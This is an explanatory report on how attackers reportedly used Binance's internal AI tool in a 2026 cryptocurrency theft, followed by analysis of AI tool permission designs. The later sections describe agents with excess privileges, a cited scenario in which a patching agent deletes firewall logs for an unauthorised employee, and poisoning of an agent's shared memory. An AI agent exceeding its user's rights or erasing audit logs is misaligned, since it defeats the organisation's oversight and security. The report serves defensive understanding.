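# The internal AI tool in the October 2026 Binance theft

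## The theft and the steps that led to it

On 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest exchange for buying, selling and storing it. It could be the largest financial theft ever, according to *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), a Reuters account carried by The Straits Times. On 3 November, Binance posted an incident report on X. It wrote that the attackers had been at work since June and that on 20 October they had used an AI tool built for Binance staff to get to the computers of engineers who work on its wallets. Binance's first notice about the theft, on 30 October, did not mention an AI tool.

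Much of the detail in the 3 November report reached the public through the press. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) has the fullest quotations; other reporters mostly paraphrased. The paraphrases disagree in places, including on how many engineers the attackers compromised. Where they do, Binance's quoted words are better evidence of what Binance claims about its own systems, but they don't establish that those claims are true.

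### How an exchange's software moves money

Cryptocurrency sits at an address on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Moving it requires a transaction with a digital signature, which is computed using a secret number, the private key for the address. The computers check that the signature is valid and that the address holds enough money, but not who wanted the transfer or why. A bank cannot reverse the payment afterwards, although the issuers of some tokens can freeze those tokens.

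An exchange has to pay withdrawals quickly and at all hours, so it keeps cryptocurrency in hot wallets, which stay connected to the internet. Staff could not sign each payment by hand, so Binance has a wallet-signing service, an internal system that applies the company's private keys to approve transfers. With such a service, the keys can stay in one place and engineers never need copies on their laptops. But a thief who can get the service to accept a request can have it sign a transfer without ever obtaining the keys, and that transfer looks like any other on the blockchain.

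A thief could use a stolen deployment token to get a request to the service. Companies commonly run their server software in containers, which are packaged programs that run in isolation from each other. To start one, an engineer presents a deployment token, a stored credential that lets anyone who holds it start containers on company servers. A copied token works as well as the original until it expires or the company cancels it. A container started with a stolen token runs alongside other programs on the company's own machines, which an outsider's laptop could not normally reach.

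An attacker could therefore reach the money using a credential from an engineer's computer. Binance says the attackers took about five months to get such a credential and use it.

### June: a tampered developer tool

The first victim, whom Binance calls "Wallet DevOps Engineer A", worked on the team that deploys and runs the company's wallet software. According to Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews*, he searched online in June for a popular AI coding tool and ended up with a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that developers use to install other software on Apple computers. He had clicked on a malicious search advertisement. A person familiar with the incident told Reuters that it put the false version above the real one in the search results.

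The AI coding tool was part of this episode only because the engineer was looking for it. It is different from the internal AI tool of October, and the accounts of the theft do not link the two.

Binance caught this intrusion and, by Muncaster's account, "replaced the device, and rotated all related credentials", meaning it issued new passwords and tokens so that stolen copies of the old ones would stop working. But *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers had already gathered information about the engineer's responsibilities and the colleagues he worked with. Replacing the laptop and resetting passwords could not take that information back. The same person familiar with the incident told Reuters that only a limited number of Binance's engineers have direct access to wallets, so even a short list of names would have been enough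 for the attackers to choose their targets.

### September: a job that did not exist

The next victim, "Software Engineer B", was looking for a new job. Someone who had seen from his profile that he worked at Binance contacted him on a legitimate recruitment platform, posing as a project director at a fictitious company.

In the first interview, he spoke to a supposed human resources representative, who shared a social media account containing personal photos and videos to win his trust. At some point he also had a video call with the supposed chief executive. The second interview took place in a popular chat app, and near the end the interviewer told him to download an "assignment" onto his work computer. The assignment was a repository, a folder of code of the kind developers exchange every day, and malicious code inside it ran while he was setting it up.

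This malware was probably disguised as a coding assignment. Binance uses the word "assignment" in the passage that Muncaster quotes, and Constantin also describes a coding test. Tom's Hardware says the malware was "disguised as a coding assistant", which would add another AI product to the story, but that is probably a mistake.

Binance called the program "zero-day malware". "Zero-day" usually refers to a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about. Here it seems to mean that security products did not yet recognise the program, since Binance said it used disguise and evasion to get past the protection on the engineer's computer. Once running, the program replaced a component of a legitimate development tool with a malicious version that could run commands and connect to a server the attackers controlled.

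Engineers A and C have "Wallet" in their job titles, but Engineer B does not. The attackers now had a working foothold inside Binance, but if the titles reflect the engineers' teams, it was on the computer of someone outside the wallet team.

### October: from one computer to two others

On 20 October the attackers used Engineer B's computer and the AI tool to gain control of two more computers, belonging to Engineer A and a "Wallet Software Engineer C". Security specialists call this lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised computer or account to others in the same organisation.

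The attackers found a deployment token on Engineer A's computer. Muncaster does not date the discovery, but October is much more likely than June. Binance replaced A's credentials after the June intrusion, so a token copied in June should not have worked by autumn. Either the attackers took the token on or after 20 October, or the June clean-up missed it, which would contradict Binance's statement that it rotated all of A's credentials.

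The next events in the press chronologies came nine days later. Between 17:15 and 19:56 on 29 October, the attackers logged on to Engineer C's computer, used the credentials they had stolen from Engineer A, started a container and ran a malicious script. Constantin reports that the script targeted the wallet-signing service. The first stolen coins moved at 20:05 UTC, nine minutes after the end of that period if the earlier times are also in UTC.

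By 20:09 five hot wallets had sent 233.46 million XRP, the currency of a payments blockchain called the XRP Ledger, to an address the attackers controlled. Other hot wallets sent about 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP, the currencies of the Solana and Optimism networks, and the attackers also took bitcoin.

After an internal alert about large transfers, Binance began to investigate, suspended withdrawals, had tokens frozen and started removing the permissions that the attackers had obtained. Suspending withdrawals was not enough. According to The Straits Times, the attackers had used 50 signing transactions "to manipulate the account", and Binance had to build new procedures to revoke authorisations while the theft was going on. Binance referred to "an advanced transaction-authorisation method", but the passages that reporters quoted give little further detail. The attackers may have given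 their own addresses a standing right to move funds, which suspending customer withdrawals would not have removed. This is an inference, but it fits Binance's notice of 30 October, which said the company had "revoked the affected address authorisation".

The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56 UTC, three hours and fifty-one minutes after the first.

### What Binance lost, froze and replaced

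Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October put the total impact at around $6.3 billion. A day later, EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026) reported that outside firms had published differing estimates, and that one of them, the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, had traced $6.36 billion in transfers across ten blockchains. The figure commonly used since 3 November is $6.34 billion, about a third of one percent lower than TRM Labs' figure. Price changes could account for a difference that small, since the stolen assets were in many currencies whose prices change by the minute.

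On 30 October Binance said that about $3 billion had been "frozen on-chain so far", meaning that the coins were still at addresses on the blockchain but their holders could not move them. By 3 November the figure had fallen to about $2.85 billion, even though there had been four more days to freeze assets. The Straits Times gives the lower figure without commenting on the higher one. Constantin, citing the news site BleepingComputer, describes the $2.85 billion as "frozen or intercepted", a slightly wider category, which makes the fall a little odder. The first figure was a round number from the night of the theft, and falling prices could also explain some of the difference. The later figure is the better one to use. It is about 45 percent of the loss, which leaves roughly $3.5 billion neither frozen nor intercepted.

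Binance had replenished 98 percent of the affected assets, its co-chief executive Richard Teng said, in remarks that Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026) summarised on 3 November. That figure counts assets Binance had replaced from any source, and the attackers still had much of the stolen money. Binance had promised on 30 October to cover every loss from company money and from its SAFU fund, an emergency reserve. Since 98 percent of $6.34 billion is about $6.2 billion, more than twice the amount that had been frozen, Binance would have had to find well over $3 billion elsewhere even if every frozen coin had already been returned to it, which is unlikely.

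### Who did it

Researchers connected the theft to North Korea within a day. IBTimes UK's *'User Funds Are Safe!'* (2026) reported the link on 30 October and said Binance had not confirmed who was responsible. The FBI then attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, its name for a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

The case for TraderTraitor rests on the FBI's assessment, because the published details of the break-in don't establish who was responsible. The press accounts of 3 and 4 November report the FBI's conclusion but not its evidence. Fake job interviews are a well-known North Korean method, and Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, told Reuters that experts and officials had warned about them for years. But he was speaking of North Korean "and other hackers", so the method doesn't identify a single group. Binance said it had detected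 and stopped 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats in 2026. That shows such groups were trying hard to get in (Barnhart described Binance as "just getting barraged"), but not that one of them was responsible on 29 October.

The sequence of events at Binance would be the same whoever was behind the theft, so who did it matters little to the question of the AI tool.

### The notice of 30 October and the report of 3 November

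Binance's two statements describe the attack differently. The notice is time-stamped 02:23 on 30 October. If that is UTC, Binance published it less than two and a half hours after the last unauthorised transfer. In a single sentence of explanation, Binance wrote that the incident "may involve a compromised DevOps engineer's laptop", through which an attacker reached a service container and submitted unauthorised withdrawals. Binance added that it had found no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. The notice does not mention fake interviews or a second or third engineer.

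Four days later, Binance had expanded its account to include events from June onwards. "It was not a single isolated breach or a simple phishing incident," the company wrote. (Phishing means using deceptive messages to get people to hand over passwords or open harmful files.)

The absence of the AI tool from Binance's first statement is weak evidence about the tool's importance. Binance was writing in the middle of the night about an attack that had barely ended, and it hedged, saying that its "initial investigation suggests" that a laptop "may" be involved. On 31 October, according to EconoTimes, the investigation had still not established how the breach unfolded. A company in that position would naturally start from the end of the chain, with the container and the credential used to start that container, and work backwards. The AI tool was further back, so one would expect it to appear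 late if investigators came across it in the course of their work.

The second statement does not contradict the first either. The finding about private keys fits the later account because a script that gets the wallet-signing service to sign does not need to copy a key. The laptop fits too, once it is clear whose it was, but the press coverage is confusing on this point. Reuters opens with two engineers whose computers the hackers compromised and a third whose computer they used to take the money. Tom's Hardware describes two targeted employees. Constantin describes one engineer in June, another in September, and "two wallet developers" on 20 October, which a reader could add up to four people.

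Binance's labels for the engineers show that three were compromised. The attackers compromised Engineer A twice, in June through the tampered tool and again on 20 October. They compromised Engineer B in September and Engineer C on 20 October. This matches the body of the Reuters story, which reports that on 20 October the attackers gained control of the systems of the June victim and a second wallet developer. The "third" engineer in the story's opening sentence is Engineer C. Because Binance had replaced Engineer A's device after June, the attackers probably compromised four computers in total.

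The deployment token was on Engineer A's computer, but the attackers launched the theft from Engineer C's. A is a DevOps engineer, so the laptop in the notice of 30 October is very probably his. If so, Binance had correctly identified the source of the token within hours but had not yet identified the other two engineers. Muncaster does not explain why the attackers used C's computer when they also controlled A's.

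The notice and the 3 November report still differ slightly about the service container. The notice says the attacker "gain[ed] access to" one, which suggests it was already running. The report says the attacker "deployed" one, which means starting a new one. The later wording is probably more accurate, because it is more specific and matches the theft of a deployment token.

Engineers A and B each installed something harmful after someone deceived them, but in the published accounts C did not. The attackers reached C's computer from inside the company, through a colleague's computer and the AI tool, and they broke into A's computer the second time in the same way.

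The 3 November report may not be Binance's final account of the theft. In its 30 October notice, Binance promised to publish a full technical account after it had finished investigating and checked its findings. It described the 3 November report as the state of its "current investigation", and Reuters called it an initial report. On 24 November, *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reported that Binance had engaged Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, and two other firms, SlowMist and Verichains, to review its security procedures.

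## What is known about the AI tool

Only one of the passages that Muncaster quotes from the 3 November report mentions the AI tool. In it, Binance lists five techniques that the attackers combined. "Compromised internal AI tooling" comes after fake interviews and malicious downloads and before "endpoint compromise", which means taking over staff computers.

Reporters describe the events of 20 October in paraphrase. Muncaster writes that the attacker "accessed an internal AI tool" from Engineer B's computer and used it to take over those of Engineers A and C. *Binance*, a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post, says the attacker took control of two wallet developers' systems with "the compromised computer plus an internal AI tool". Muncaster quotes whole sentences from Binance about Engineer B's download in September and the launch of the theft on 29 October, but none about 20 October,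 so the verbs in his account of that day may be his own.

The two paraphrases agree on the date, the result and Engineer B's computer as the starting point, but differ slightly on how the attackers reached the tool. In Muncaster's more specific version, they went through Engineer B's computer, perhaps while he was still signed in. Reuters mentions the computer and the tool side by side, which would also fit attackers who reached the tool another way, such as with a stolen password. Nothing in the Reuters version contradicts Muncaster's.

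Constantin credits Reuters with reporting the findings and describes 20 October in nearly the same words. The Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) also summarises Reuters in *币安63亿美元被盗案内幕* (2026). These four articles probably come from only two readings of Binance's text, so they add less evidence than four independent reports would.

### Where each claim comes from

The main claims about the tool differ a good deal in how close they are to Binance's own words.

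| Standing | Claim | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by Binance | The attackers' techniques included "compromised internal AI tooling" | Binance, in a passage that Muncaster quotes |
| Paraphrased by the press | The attackers reached the tool through Engineer B's computer | Muncaster |
| Paraphrased by the press | They used it in gaining control of Engineer A's and Engineer C's computers | Muncaster; Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post |
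| Paraphrased by the press | Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls | Muncaster |
| Inferred | The tool "worked exactly as designed" and inherited the engineer's access | One commentator |
| Inferred | The tool gave the attackers control of the wallets, or permission to sign transfers | Some press summaries |

The claim that the tool "worked exactly as designed" is plausible, but neither Binance's quoted words nor the paraphrases directly support it. A company would not normally call a tool "compromised" if it meant that the tool had behaved properly, although the word is loose enough to allow that reading.

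Inherited access, the other half of that claim, could explain the events of 20 October only if Engineer B already had some route to his colleagues' computers, or to something those computers would run. The attackers already controlled his computer, so they could already reach most of what he could reach. A tool limited to his permissions would have saved them time and perhaps shown them where to look, but it would not have given them access to anything he could not reach himself. Such a route is possible in a software company, where engineers share code all day. The tool may also have had wider access than he did, in which case "inherited" is the wrong word.

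### Whether the attackers broke into the tool or only operated it

Attackers can "compromise" a tool of this kind in two different ways. One is to break into the tool itself, by changing its code or settings, stealing the credentials it stores, or planting instructions in the material it reads. The tool may then behave wrongly for everyone who uses it, and Engineers A and C could have been harmed just by using it as they did every day.

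Alternatively, an intruder can operate the tool from an employee's computer while the tool itself works normally. The intruder's requests look like ordinary ones from Engineer B. Nobody else's use is affected, and the company can end the misuse by cutting off his account.

If the attackers broke in, Binance has to find and fix the vulnerability they used. But if they only operated the tool, there may be no such vulnerability, and Binance has to reconsider how much any one employee's account should be able to do with it.

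Some reporters used words that suggest the tool was broken into. The headline of *假招聘、恶意软件、内部AI工具被黑，币安披露“史上最大加密货币劫案”细节* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Jiemian News (界面新闻), describes the internal AI tool as hacked. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack*, calls it "a hijacked AI tool", and Slashdot refers to "compromised internal AI tools".

Other reports use words that suggest the wrong people used a working tool. *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (Makhana Mornings, 2026), a post on a small blog, describes "misuse" of the tool, while *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) has the neutral word "used". Landymore also switches to "leverage" when he describes the October theft.

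Other accounts use verbs that fit either reading. EconoTimes writes in *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) that the internal AI tools "helped" the attackers reach wallet engineers' devices. Betz writes in *Binance details how a fake job interview led* (2026) that the compromised computer and the tool "allegedly enabled" the theft.

The stronger words for what happened to the tool probably all come from Binance's list of techniques, so counting them would be a poor way to decide what happened. Jiemian's article begins with a translation of the passage containing that list, and Slashdot repeats Binance's adjective, "compromised". Security specialists also use that word broadly, for example for an email account that still works normally but whose password has been stolen. Binance may have meant that its tool was compromised only in this sense.

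The paraphrases of the step itself are better evidence because they describe what the attackers did. In both, the attackers use or access the tool, and neither mentions any change to it. This favours the reading in which an intruder operated a working tool from Engineer B's computer, but only moderately. Attackers who operate a tool can later alter it, and a one-sentence summary could easily leave that out.

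There was probably only one tool, perhaps with some connected software that Binance counts as part of it. Reuters and Muncaster both refer to one tool, including in Muncaster's account of the clean-up. However, Binance's word "tooling" can cover several programs, and EconoTimes and Slashdot both use the plural.

### The tool reached computers, not wallets

Some accounts give the AI tool a larger part than Binance does. Constantin opens by writing that the hackers, after five months of getting into employees' computers, used the tool "to take control of the exchange's wallets". This combines two events that the article later separates. The later passage, which matches Reuters and Muncaster, says that the attackers used the tool on 20 October to gain control of two developers' systems, and nine days later used stolen credentials to run a script against the wallet-signing service.

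*币安：一场假面试引发的63亿美元加密货币劫案* (2026), from the Chinese business publisher Caixin (财新网), makes a similar leap in its subheading, which says the hackers used the internal AI tool to obtain signing permission. By the other accounts, they needed the deployment token on Engineer A's computer for that. The tool helped them get to the computer, and so contributed to their reaching the signing service, but no account of the individual steps says it gave them permission to sign anything.

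The AI tool does not appear at all in the published sequence of events for 29 October, the day of the theft.

If the attackers took control of the wallets through the AI tool, Binance must have connected the tool to the system that approves transfers. That would have been a much more serious decision than letting it work with engineers' computers. Nothing in these accounts shows that Binance made that connection.

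### What the public accounts leave out

Phoenix notes that the Reuters coverage neither names the tool nor fully explains how it worked in the attack. Muncaster, who writes for a security trade magazine and quotes Binance's post at length, doesn't give these details either, though such a reporter would be expected to include them if they were in the post. This suggests that the post omits them but doesn't prove it, because the reporters used only parts of a long text.

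Neither the tool's name nor its maker is given. "Internal" means that Binance's staff use the tool, but Binance may not have written it, since companies often set up a commercial product for their own staff and call it internal. Binance rebuilt the tool, which suggests that it controlled at least the settings and the connections to other company systems.

The accounts also do not identify the AI model behind the tool. Binance's phrase "AI tooling" does not confirm that it ran on a large language model, though a chat assistant or coding agent in 2026 almost certainly would, possibly on another company's. Without this information, nobody can fairly blame the events of 20 October on a weakness in a particular company's model.

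**What it could read or run.** The only clue is that the attackers gained control of two more computers, which required either a way to run programs on them or the means to log in. An AI agent with permission to run commands might have let them run the programs, while an assistant that only searches company documents might have given them a password if someone had left one where it could find it. The published descriptions fit both kinds of tool, which would need very different safeguards.

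The tool may have acted with Engineer B's permissions, its own permissions, or a mixture of the two. An earlier statement from Binance does not show which. *币安63亿美元被盗，源头竟是一台工程师笔记本* (2026), a 31 October account by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that co-chief executive Richard Teng said the attack had not merely exploited one engineer's permissions. That would be true whatever permissions the tool had, because the attackers used Engineer A's credentials from Engineer C's computer.

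The same article reports that Binance had "found other vulnerabilities" and was still gathering facts. Binance did not say whether the AI tool was one of them, and the phrase could equally refer to the fake interview or to something in the wallet system.

**Approval.** It is also unclear whether the tool asked a person to confirm an action before carrying it out. This might not have stopped the attackers, who could have approved the request themselves if it appeared on Engineer B's screen.

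**Logs.** Binance dated the step to 20 October, so some record of it must have survived. That record could have come from the AI tool or from the three engineers' computers. The press accounts do not describe the attackers' requests or report whether they looked unusual at the time. The first alert Reuters mentions concerned the large transfers on 29 October. An earlier alert may have gone unreported, but the attackers still kept their access for nine days after 20 October.

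The missing requests also make it hard to judge how much the tool did on its own. An attacker might have typed a precise command for the tool to pass on, or might have given it a broad goal and let it work out the steps. Makhana Mornings rightly notes that Binance's report does not establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft. The accounts describe a campaign by people who spent months choosing targets and conducting interviews, and who used the AI tool for one step.

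The outside reviews that Binance has commissioned may not fill these gaps. They will validate the company's current security infrastructure and assess its readiness for the future, according to iProUP's *Binance contrata a Mandiant, SlowMist y Verichains para otra revisión de seguridad* (2026). That is different from reconstructing what happened in October, and by November the reviewers would be examining a tool that Binance had already rebuilt. The detailed technical post-mortem that Binance promised on 30 October is more likely to contain the missing facts.

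### What Binance changed afterwards

Muncaster reports that Binance says it has rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls, which are the rules about who may use a system and what the system may reach. Teng told CNBC that the rebuilding was complete by 3 November, five days after the theft, according to an extract on Slashdot. Neither account describes the new rules or explains how the old ones fell short.

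The rebuilding is only weak evidence that the tool was faulty. After an intrusion, companies routinely replace whatever the attackers may have touched, because checking that a system is clean is often harder than replacing it. Binance also replaced the affected engineers' computers, and nobody takes this to mean that the computers were defective.

The work on the access controls is somewhat more informative. If the only problem had been an intruder using Engineer B's computer, Binance could have ended it by disabling his account and replacing the computer. Changing the rules for the tool suggests that Binance thought the old rules had let someone do too much. This would fit either an intruder who operated a working tool with broad permissions or a break-in made possible by weak controls. But after losing $6.34 billion, Binance might have tightened every rule it could find, whether or not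 these had failed.

Binance rebuilt the tool and did not announce that it was withdrawing it. It presumably expects staff to keep using an AI tool of this kind and believes tighter controls can make the risk acceptable. Outsiders cannot check that belief from the published descriptions.

### Three separate roles for AI, and the "vibe coding" headline

AI enters accounts of the theft in three places, and reporters have sometimes blended them.

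One AI tool in the accounts is the coding tool that Engineer A was looking for in June. Binance said, in the CNBC extract, that he downloaded the tampered copy of Homebrew "to install a popular AI coding tool", so he seems to have wanted Homebrew only for that purpose. The accounts do not report whether he got the AI tool running, and they do not allege that it did anything wrong.

The evidence that the attackers used AI is thin. Constantin mentions warnings from security experts that North Korean hacking groups may be using AI to steal cryptocurrency, but those warnings are about what such groups can do in general. Landymore suggests that the attackers might have used AI to make the personal photos and videos they showed to Engineer B, but acknowledges that this is unclear from the report. Binance called the deception "more advanced and deceptive than previously seen social engineering approaches",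 but skilled impostors can manage that with stolen pictures. AI may well have helped somewhere in a campaign this long, since by 2026 it was commonly used to write code and messages, but these accounts contain no evidence that it did.

The attackers used Binance's own AI tool on 20 October. This is the only one of the three cases in which Binance reports that an AI system contributed to the intrusion. The commentator Ori Segal argues that the tool was the new element in the attack.

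According to the headline of Landymore's article, the theft "Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding". Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI system write the code, often without reading the result closely. The usual concern is that the code contains mistakes nobody has noticed.

Nothing in the accounts suggests that this happened at Binance, and none of them traces any step of the attack to code written by an AI system. The headline is based on the June download, which Landymore describes as an employee deciding to "indulge in some vibe coding" by installing an AI coding tool. Landymore is guessing at what the employee meant to do with the tool, since professional programmers also use such tools for code that they review line by line.

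Engineer A was harmed by a fake copy of an installer that has nothing to do with AI. A better argument for the headline is that he would not have clicked on that advertisement if he had not wanted an AI coding tool, so the attackers used the popularity of these tools to lure him. But any software that many engineers search for could serve the same purpose.

The June intrusion was also only one of several causes, as the body of Landymore's own article makes clear. It gave the attackers information about the wallet team, but they still needed Engineer B's computer to use the AI tool in October. If that tool was a coding assistant, AI coding played a larger part in the theft than the June download shows. Even then, an intruder would have been using the assistant, which is a different problem from employees trusting code they had not read.

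## How an AI tool's permissions can extend an intruder's reach

Outsiders do not know how Binance designed its AI tool. Companies build such tools in several ways, and the design largely determines what an intruder gains by using one from an employee's computer. Binance's tool may have used one of the three designs below.

A permission lets a particular person or program do a particular thing, such as read one folder or restart one server. Companies attach permissions to accounts, which belong to engineers and also to many programs. A program that backs up files at night, for example, signs in through its own account, called a service account, which has its own permissions. Least privilege is the rule that each person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. Under this rule, the backup program may read the files but not delete them.

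A language model only produces text. It can act only through software that turns some of that text into requests to other systems, for instance to search a document store or run a command on a server. Each request carries a credential, and the receiving system checks what that credential allows but has no information about who typed the original question or why. What an AI tool can do to a company's systems therefore depends heavily on which credentials the company has given that software.

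According to the identity-software company Descope, an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in several steps and chooses its own actions) may get those credentials from the person using it, a service account, or another agent that hands it a task.

### A tool that acts as its user

In the simplest design, the tool uses its user's account. When an engineer asks it to find a document, the document store treats the request as the engineer's and returns only documents the engineer could already open.

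OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, recommends this design in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, its entry on AI systems that can do more than they should. In its example, a tool that reads a user's code should require the user to sign in and should then get only the access it needs. Google gives makers of phone apps similar advice in Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, reasoning that the model then can't do anything the user isn't allowed to do.

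Such a tool returns only what the engineer could already open, so an intruder at the engineer's computer mainly gains speed from it. An intruder new to a large company does not know where anything is, who runs which system or what the internal names mean. A tool that can search years of documents and explain unfamiliar code could save the intruder weeks of reading, leaving the company less time to discover the intrusion.

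An AI tool can extend an intruder's reach even if it has only the engineer's own permissions. An intruder who controls the engineer's computer may still be unable to use some of those permissions, because some systems require a fresh password or the touch of a physical security key at each login. If the AI tool stays signed in to those systems, the intruder can use it to get into them without passing the login check.

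### A tool that acts through a service account

Many companies find it easier to give the tool its own account. Administrators then set up one account rather than thousands, and the tool can work when nobody is signed in. But every request carries the same credential, whoever made it, and that credential often has to give access to everything the whole staff needs.

OWASP describes a typical mistake in which a company sets up a tool to read the current user's documents but connects it to the document store through a privileged account that can open everyone's. Unless the tool checks what the user is allowed to see before it fetches anything, anyone who can type a request can reach whatever that account can reach.

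A tool that uses a service account is much more useful to an intruder than one that acts as its user, because the intruder gains rights that the engineer never had. If the service account can run commands on staff computers, the intruder can also control colleagues' machines.

Six cyber security agencies from five countries describe a similar, invented case in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA (2026), one of the six, announced on 1 May. A company gives an AI agent that installs security patches broad permission to write files on company devices. A malicious employee asks the agent to apply a patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The employee is not in the privileged IT group, but the agent's own permissions allow it to delete the logs, and nothing checks the employee's. An outsider who has taken over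 an employee's computer is in the same position as that employee.

A company can also have this problem without realizing it. The guidance warns about systems that check permissions only at startup and then rely on the stored result. Such a tool's design documents include a permission check, but an intruder who arrives later can use an approval that no longer applies.

Audit logs can also mislead investigators. In another scenario from the guidance, an attacker works through a purchasing agent with excessive privileges, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

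### A tool that can change what other computers trust

An AI tool can affect an engineer's computer without having access to it. Engineers' computers constantly use shared code, settings and installation scripts that other people wrote. If the tool can change one of these, the change reaches other engineers in the usual way, and their computers run it with those engineers' permissions.

Coding tools often have this ability because they are used to change shared code. An OWASP report from June 2026, summarised in VPNCentral's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*, warns that coding agents can affect code repositories, cloud systems and the automated pipelines that build and release software.

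The intruder's gain here depends on who trusts the altered material, which a list of the tool's permissions will not show. Computer scientists distinguish permissions from authority. Course slides from Aarhus University (2023) define permissions as direct access rights. Authority usually means everything that a person or program can bring about, including through others. For example, someone with permission to change one file may have authority over a hundred computers that rely on it.

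AI tools have also added a new kind of shared material, text that colleagues' AI tools read. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes attackers who plant false content in an agent's long-term memory, or in the documents it consults, to influence what it does weeks later. Suppose two engineers use separate sessions of the same assistant, each limited to its user's permissions but consulting the same store of notes. An intruder in one engineer's session could leave text there that the other engineer's assistant later reads and follows, using the other engineer's permissions. Because both sessions would stay within their limits, restricting the assistant to its user's permissions would not prevent this.

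A long-standing safeguard for shared code is to have a second engineer approve each change. This works only if the AI tool cannot skip the approval, and few companies review shared notes as strictly as they review code.

### The rule in symbols

Let U be the set of things the user may reach, and S the set of things the service account may reach.

- A tool that acts as its user can reach U.
- A tool that acts through a service account, without checking the user, can reach S.
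- A tool that acts through a service account and also checks the user can reach U ∩ S, the overlap of the two sets.

An intruder at the user's computer already has all or most of U, so it is more useful to measure what the tool adds. The tool adds nothing if it acts as its user. It also adds nothing if it checks both sets, because their overlap lies within U. An unchecked service account adds S \ U, which is everything in S that is not in U.

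In an example with invented numbers, a company has 1,000 internal systems, counting each staff computer as one. One engineer has permission to access 40 of them. The AI tool's service account has permission to access 300, including 25 of the engineer's 40.

| Design (invented numbers) | Reach through the tool | New to the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as its user (U) | 40 | 0 |
| Service account, user unchecked (S) | 300 | 275 |
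| Service account, user checked (U ∩ S) | 25 | 0 |

With the unchecked account, the intruder can reach 315 systems instead of 40. If the 275 additional systems include two colleagues' computers, the intruder can take those over by asking the AI tool.

Suppose the company applies least privilege and cuts the service account to 60 systems, including the same 25. The unchecked tool then adds 35 systems to the intruder's reach rather than 275, but the colleagues' computers are still exposed if they are among the 35. Checking the user removes the problem entirely if the check works. A careful company also keeps S small, to limit the damage if the check fails.

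The table leaves out the effects of changing shared material, such as scripts that other computers run. Suppose one of the 25 systems in the overlap stores setup scripts, and 120 colleagues' computers run the latest script every morning. The engineer and the tool are both allowed to change the scripts, so a request to change one passes the check on both sets. The intruder could then run code on 120 computers, even if none of them is in U or S. The rule covers only what an account may access directly, and most of the reach in this example is indirect.

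### What it takes to reach two more computers

A tool limited to U helps an intruder search and work faster but grants no new rights. But according to press accounts of the Binance theft, the attackers used the AI tool and one engineer's computer to gain control of two other computers. If permissions explain that step, at least one of three things must have been true.

Engineer B's permissions may already have extended to his colleagues' computers. He probably could not log in to them directly, since companies seldom let software engineers do that. But his permissions could have extended further than anyone intended, for instance if an administrator's password had been left in a document he could open. In that case, the AI tool would have helped the intruder by finding the password.

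Alternatively, the tool may have had more access than U, through a service account or credentials stored inside it. This possibility includes both an attacker who only typed requests and one who broke into the tool and stole those credentials.

The remaining possibility is that the two colleagues, or their computers, trusted something the tool delivered, such as a code change, a setting or a message.

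These explanations can overlap. None of them applies if the attackers got in through an unrelated software flaw on the two computers and used the AI tool only to find out whose computers to target. The press accounts mention no such flaw, but they are too brief to rule one out.

Binance's mistake depends on which explanation is right. If U already reached the two computers, Binance had given an ordinary engineer too much access, and the attackers could probably still have reached them without the AI tool, but more slowly. If the tool had more access than U, the mistake was in the tool's permissions, and an intruder without the tool would have had to find another way to reach the computers.

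### The confused deputy

Programmers knew long before AI tools that a program with more authority than its caller could be dangerous. *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy's classic 1988 account, describes what he called a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. A customer could name a file in which the compiler should write debugging information. The compiler also saved statistics about how people used the programming language to a file in its own directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging information. The customer had no permission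 to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write in its own directory, but some people had legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

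The code that wrote the debugging file was correct until someone widened the compiler's permissions for a different purpose. The same can easily happen to an AI tool. If an administrator adds a permission to its service account for a new job, every old feature of the tool can use that permission too.

Hardy argues that the compiler had "authority stemming from two sources", its caller and its own permissions, and could not specify which one the operating system should apply. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would have a separate one for its statistics. A customer with no right to the billing file could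 not give the compiler a capability for that file.

The story also shows a limit of the overlap rule. Customers had no right to write to the statistics file, so a compiler that always checked both U and S could not have recorded its statistics. In a message quoted on a W3C mailing list (2022), the computer scientist Alan Karp wrote that one of the two file names in Hardy's example should use the user's permissions and the other the deputy's. An AI tool should likewise be able to write to its own activity log, but its users should not. The overlap is the right limit for what the tool does on a user's behalf, but the tool needs S for its own record-keeping.

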